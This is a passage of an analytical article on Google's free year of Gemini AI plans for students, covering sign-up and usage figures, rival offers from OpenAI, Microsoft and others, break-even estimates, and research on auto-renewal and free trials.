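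Google seems to have released a sign-up figure only for India, where more than two million students got the free year of AI Pro, according to EducationWorld's *Over 2 million students in India gain free access to Google's advanced*. India has more than 40 million students in higher education, so about one in twenty took it. The same article says that India has more Gemini users aged 18 to 24 than any other country and uses Guided Learning the most. India has so many students that it could lead on both measures even if only a small share of them used Gemini.

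Google has published no renewal figures for students. The first American plans ran out after finals in spring 2026 and the first Indian ones in July, so Google must know by now how many of those students went on to pay.

Google (2025) reported that the Gemini app had more than 650 million monthly users in autumn 2025. By October 2026 it had more than a billion, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). The Next Web wrote that Gemini had already passed a billion in July, but Pichai (2026), the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, gave a figure of 950 million that month in *Q2 2026 earnings call*. He also said that daily users had tripled in a year. Monthly users had roughly doubled over that time, from the 450 million that Alphabet reported in July 2025, so the average user was opening the app more often.

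Students can't account for much of the growth in monthly users. Even if all of the roughly 19 million college students in the US had been new to Gemini and claimed the plan, they would make up less than 2% of a billion users. They could matter more for daily use, since a student with an essay due may open the app several times a day.

Alphabet is much less specific about paying customers. It reported more than 300 million paid subscriptions in autumn 2025, more than 325 million in Google's *Q4 earnings call*, and 350 million in Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026). These totals include YouTube and plain cloud storage. 9to5Google (2025) reported that Google One, which covers both storage and the AI plans, had 150 million subscribers in May 2025. Rijo notes that Alphabet didn't disclose in its October results how many people pay for an AI plan or how much the Gemini app earns.

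In April 2026, Pichai called the first quarter the strongest yet for Google's consumer AI plans. Student renewals can't have contributed much to that, because hardly any of the free years had ended. Students on free plans could have contributed if Alphabet counts them as subscribers, but it didn't say whether it does. (On the same call, Pichai specified "non-trial subscribers" when talking about YouTube Music and Premium.)

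### What rivals offered students

OpenAI made ChatGPT Plus free for American and Canadian students about two weeks before Google's first offer. Other AI companies also tried to attract students in 2025 and 2026, though few gave them a full year of free access.

| Company and date | What students got | Price and length | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, August 2026 | AI Pro in the US, AI Plus elsewhere | free for 12 months, then $19.99 or $4.99 a month | aged 18 or over, enrolled, payment method on file |
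| OpenAI, spring 2025 | ChatGPT Plus, normally $20 a month | free for about two months, until the end of May | enrolled at a college in the US or Canada |
| Microsoft, autumn 2025 | Microsoft 365 Personal, with its Copilot assistant | free for 12 months | enrolled at a US college |
| Anthropic, from April 2025 | Claude for Education | free to the student; the university pays | only at universities with an agreement |
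| Perplexity, 2025 | Perplexity Pro, normally $20 a month | a reduced monthly price | proof of enrolment |
| xAI, by May 2026 | SuperGrok | free for two months | an email address ending in .edu |

The xAI row relies on OpenTheRank's *Gemini Student Discount 2026* (2026), a discount guide that isn't always reliable. It says Google's 12-month offer closed in January, three months before the American deadline.

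Microsoft's offer was the closest to Google's. Both included software that students already used for coursework, with an AI assistant built in. Anthropic's approach differed the most. Students at participating universities get Claude without giving Anthropic a card number, but students elsewhere get nothing from the deal.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, shortly before Google's announcement. Android Authority says it offers homework help and includes Study Mode. Google's free year is only for adults in college, so the two offers don't compete directly, but a student who has used ChatGPT since 15 may not want to switch at 18, even for a free plan. Google's free SAT practice and study notebooks give it a way to reach some of the same teenagers.

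In India, companies also competed for people who weren't students. In July 2025, two days after Google announced its student offer there, Perplexity and the phone company Airtel announced a free year of Perplexity Pro for all of Airtel's roughly 360 million customers. That autumn, OpenAI gave Indians a free year of ChatGPT Go, its cheaper plan. Google and another phone company, Reliance Jio, offered 18 months of AI Pro to customers on certain 5G plans, starting with those aged 18 to 25. Young Indians on those plans could therefore get the same subscription whether or not they were studying, so support for education doesn't easily explain why Google gave it away.

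### When a free year pays for itself

Google earns back the cost of a free year from subscriptions if enough students stay and pay for long enough:

break-even share = extra cost of the free year ÷ (monthly profit × months paid)

Only the prices in this example come from Google. The rest are assumptions. Suppose the free year costs Google $36 more per student than letting the same student use free Gemini. The average is low because many people claim a plan and rarely open it. Those who stay use it more, so suppose each of them costs $5.99 a month to serve. At $19.99 a month, that leaves a profit of $14. If they stay for twelve months on average, the break-even share is:

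36 ÷ (14 × 12) = 21%

The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| | AI Pro, light use | AI Pro, heavy use | AI Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly price | $19.99 | $19.99 | $4.99 |
| Extra cost of the free year (assumed) | $36 | $84 | $12 |
| Monthly cost of a paying student (assumed) | $5.99 | $9.99 | $1.99 |
| Monthly profit | $14 | $10 | $3 |
| Months paid (assumed) | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Break-even share | 21% | 70% | 33% |

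If students on AI Pro with light use stayed for two years instead of one, only about 11% would have to pay for Google to break even. But some students would have bought the plan anyway. If 30 in every 1,000 would have paid for the whole year, Google gives up $5,040 in profit on them, and the one-year break-even share rises from 21% to about 24%. Google would also earn less from anyone who moved to the student bundle with YouTube Premium, which MacRumors lists at $8.99 a month.

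Google's real costs are probably falling. Alphabet said in April that it had cut the cost of its core AI answers in Search by more than 30% since moving to Gemini 3. In July, Pichai said answers in AI Mode were cheaper than at any time since launch. Neither statement included a dollar figure, and a long task in Gemini Spark needs far more computing than a search.

However, Pichai also said in July that Google was "supply constrained", meaning that customers wanted more AI computing than it could provide. When computing is scarce, serving a student also costs Google what a business would have paid for the same capacity. This may be one reason students in most countries now get the cheaper plan, which has half the usage allowance of AI Pro.

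Google can also gain from students who never pay. In the first quarter of 2026, it earned $60.4 billion from advertising in Search and related products, compared with $12.4 billion from subscriptions, platforms and devices. Alphabet is already testing ads in AI Mode. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 students would have moved their searches to a rival, but the free year keeps them with Google for five years. If each brings in $60 of advertising profit a year, they would cover $30,000 of the free year's $36,000 cost. To cover the rest, 36 of the 1,000 students, or less than 4%, would have to pay for a year of AI Pro.

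### Forgetting to cancel and reasons to stay

Google charges students automatically when the free year ends, and research on other subscriptions suggests that Google will earn money from students who no longer want the plan. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2023) examined card payments for ten popular services. Customers may have to enter new details to keep a subscription when their bank replaces their card, and cancellations jumped at that point. This suggests that many customers had been paying out of inattention, which raised the services' revenue by an estimated 14% to more than 200%.

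A few owners of Google's Pixel phones had this experience with AI Pro. In 2025, Android Authority described a Reddit discussion among people whose free year, which came with the phone, was about to end. Several had nearly missed the date, and one had already been charged. These anecdotes come from people who chose to post, so they don't show how common the problem is.

Google promised on both its training page and its UK store page to send reminders to students who claimed the 2025 offer. It would have little reason to do that if it wanted to profit from their forgetfulness. But students can easily miss an email, and they still have to act on it.

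Students who forget to cancel probably matter less to Google than those who choose to stay. Suppose 100 of 1,000 students keep AI Pro for two years and another 100 forget to cancel for two months. Using the light-use figures above, the first group brings in $33,600 and the second about $4,000, even if the forgetful students cost nothing to serve. Together, the two groups just cover the $36,000 cost.

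Automatic renewal also puts people off. In *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia* (2023), Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain describe an experiment with about two million readers of a European newspaper. Between 24% and 36% fewer readers took a trial subscription that would renew automatically than one that would end by itself. The readers who were put off seem to have known they might forget to cancel. Students may be less cautious about Google's offer because they get a whole year free, but some have presumably refused to enter a card number because they might forget to cancel.

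A long free trial isn't an obvious way to sell software either. *Design and Evaluation of Optimal Free Trials* (Yoganarasimhan, Barzegary and Pani, 2022) reports an experiment in which a software company randomly gave new users 7, 14 or 30 days free. The 7-day trial led to about 6% more subscriptions than the 30-day one. Customers who join through free trials also tend to be worth less to a company than other customers, by an average of 59% in a study of a digital television service (Datta, Foubert and van Heerde, 2015).

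A free year makes more sense if Google wants students to build up things they would miss when it ends, especially stored files. A student with more files than a free account can hold has a reason to start paying, though perhaps only for AI Plus or a storage-only plan.

A student's saved notebooks are more likely to keep her using Gemini than to keep her subscribed, because she can use study notebooks for free. She could upload her lecture slides to ChatGPT in a few minutes, but she would probably lose the record of which topics she had mastered, and she would have to set up her quizzes again. However, a student with 120 sources in one notebook exceeds the free limit of 50, so she may have to split it up when the plan ends.

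In theory a student can easily drop the habit of using Gemini, but it may last longer than her other reasons for staying. By the end of the year she knows how to word a request and where to find her old chats, and the Gemini button is already in Gmail and Docs. Another chatbot would have to be clearly better before she bothered to learn it, which gives Gemini an advantage when several are about equally good, as they were in late 2026.

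### Google's account and its critics'

Google presents the offer as help with studying. Shen writes that it lets students "make the most of this school year", and Okosi, who runs Google's business in Africa, writes that it should help them excel in coursework and research. Google has also funded education in ways that don't lead directly to a subscription. In August 2025, it promised $1 billion over three years for American education, along with free AI training and career certificates for every college student in the country. Some of the $1 billion is cloud computing, which costs Google less to provide than its list price.

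Technology journalists mostly see the offer as a bid for users. According to The Next Web, Engadget's Bonk thought Google was probably trying to raise Gemini's engagement figures. The Next Web wrote that Google had a chance to make Gemini a daily habit for young people "before a rival does". Android Authority called the offer "a stellar deal" but contrasted it with ChatGPT for Teens, which discourages students from letting AI finish their homework. It wrote that Google was giving college students a free year and "hoping they lean on it all semester".

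A company can want both, and the study tools fit Google's explanation well. Most are free, and teenagers who can't claim the subscription can use many of them. The wider list of countries also fits. Millions of students who couldn't have afforded AI Plus can now get it free for a year, and a student in Nairobi with a slow laptop and little storage may get more from it than an American student gets from AI Pro.

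But the terms of the subscription fit the critics' account better. Google already offers Gemini for Education to schools and universities at no extra charge, so it could have raised the limits on those accounts without asking students for a payment card. Instead, it put the offer on personal accounts, which benefit students by letting them keep their notebooks after graduation but which they can also go on paying for. Google also gave the stronger plan to students in the US, one of the countries where people can best afford to renew. If access were the main aim, the stronger plan would do more good in countries where hardly anyone can pay for it.

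The October changes are also hard to reconcile with a policy of wider access. Seven weeks after announcing the student offer, Google stopped letting free users choose stronger models and removed Pro from AI Plus. A 17-year-old or a part-time learner who didn't qualify for the offer had less than before. A shortage of computing capacity may explain the changes, but according to Rijo, Google gave no reason in its help pages.

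Google has data that could settle much of the dispute. It could publish the share of paying students who used Gemini in the month before their first payment. If most did, habit or usefulness would explain the renewals, but if many hadn't opened the app for weeks, Google would be profiting from students who forgot to cancel. It could also report how many students who claimed the offer had never used a paid AI plan, since the offer widens access mainly for them.

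A change in the terms would be even more informative. The newspaper experiment suggests that more students would accept the free year if it ended automatically unless they chose to continue. Google would lose payments from students who forget to cancel, and probably from some who meant to stay but didn't get around to renewing.
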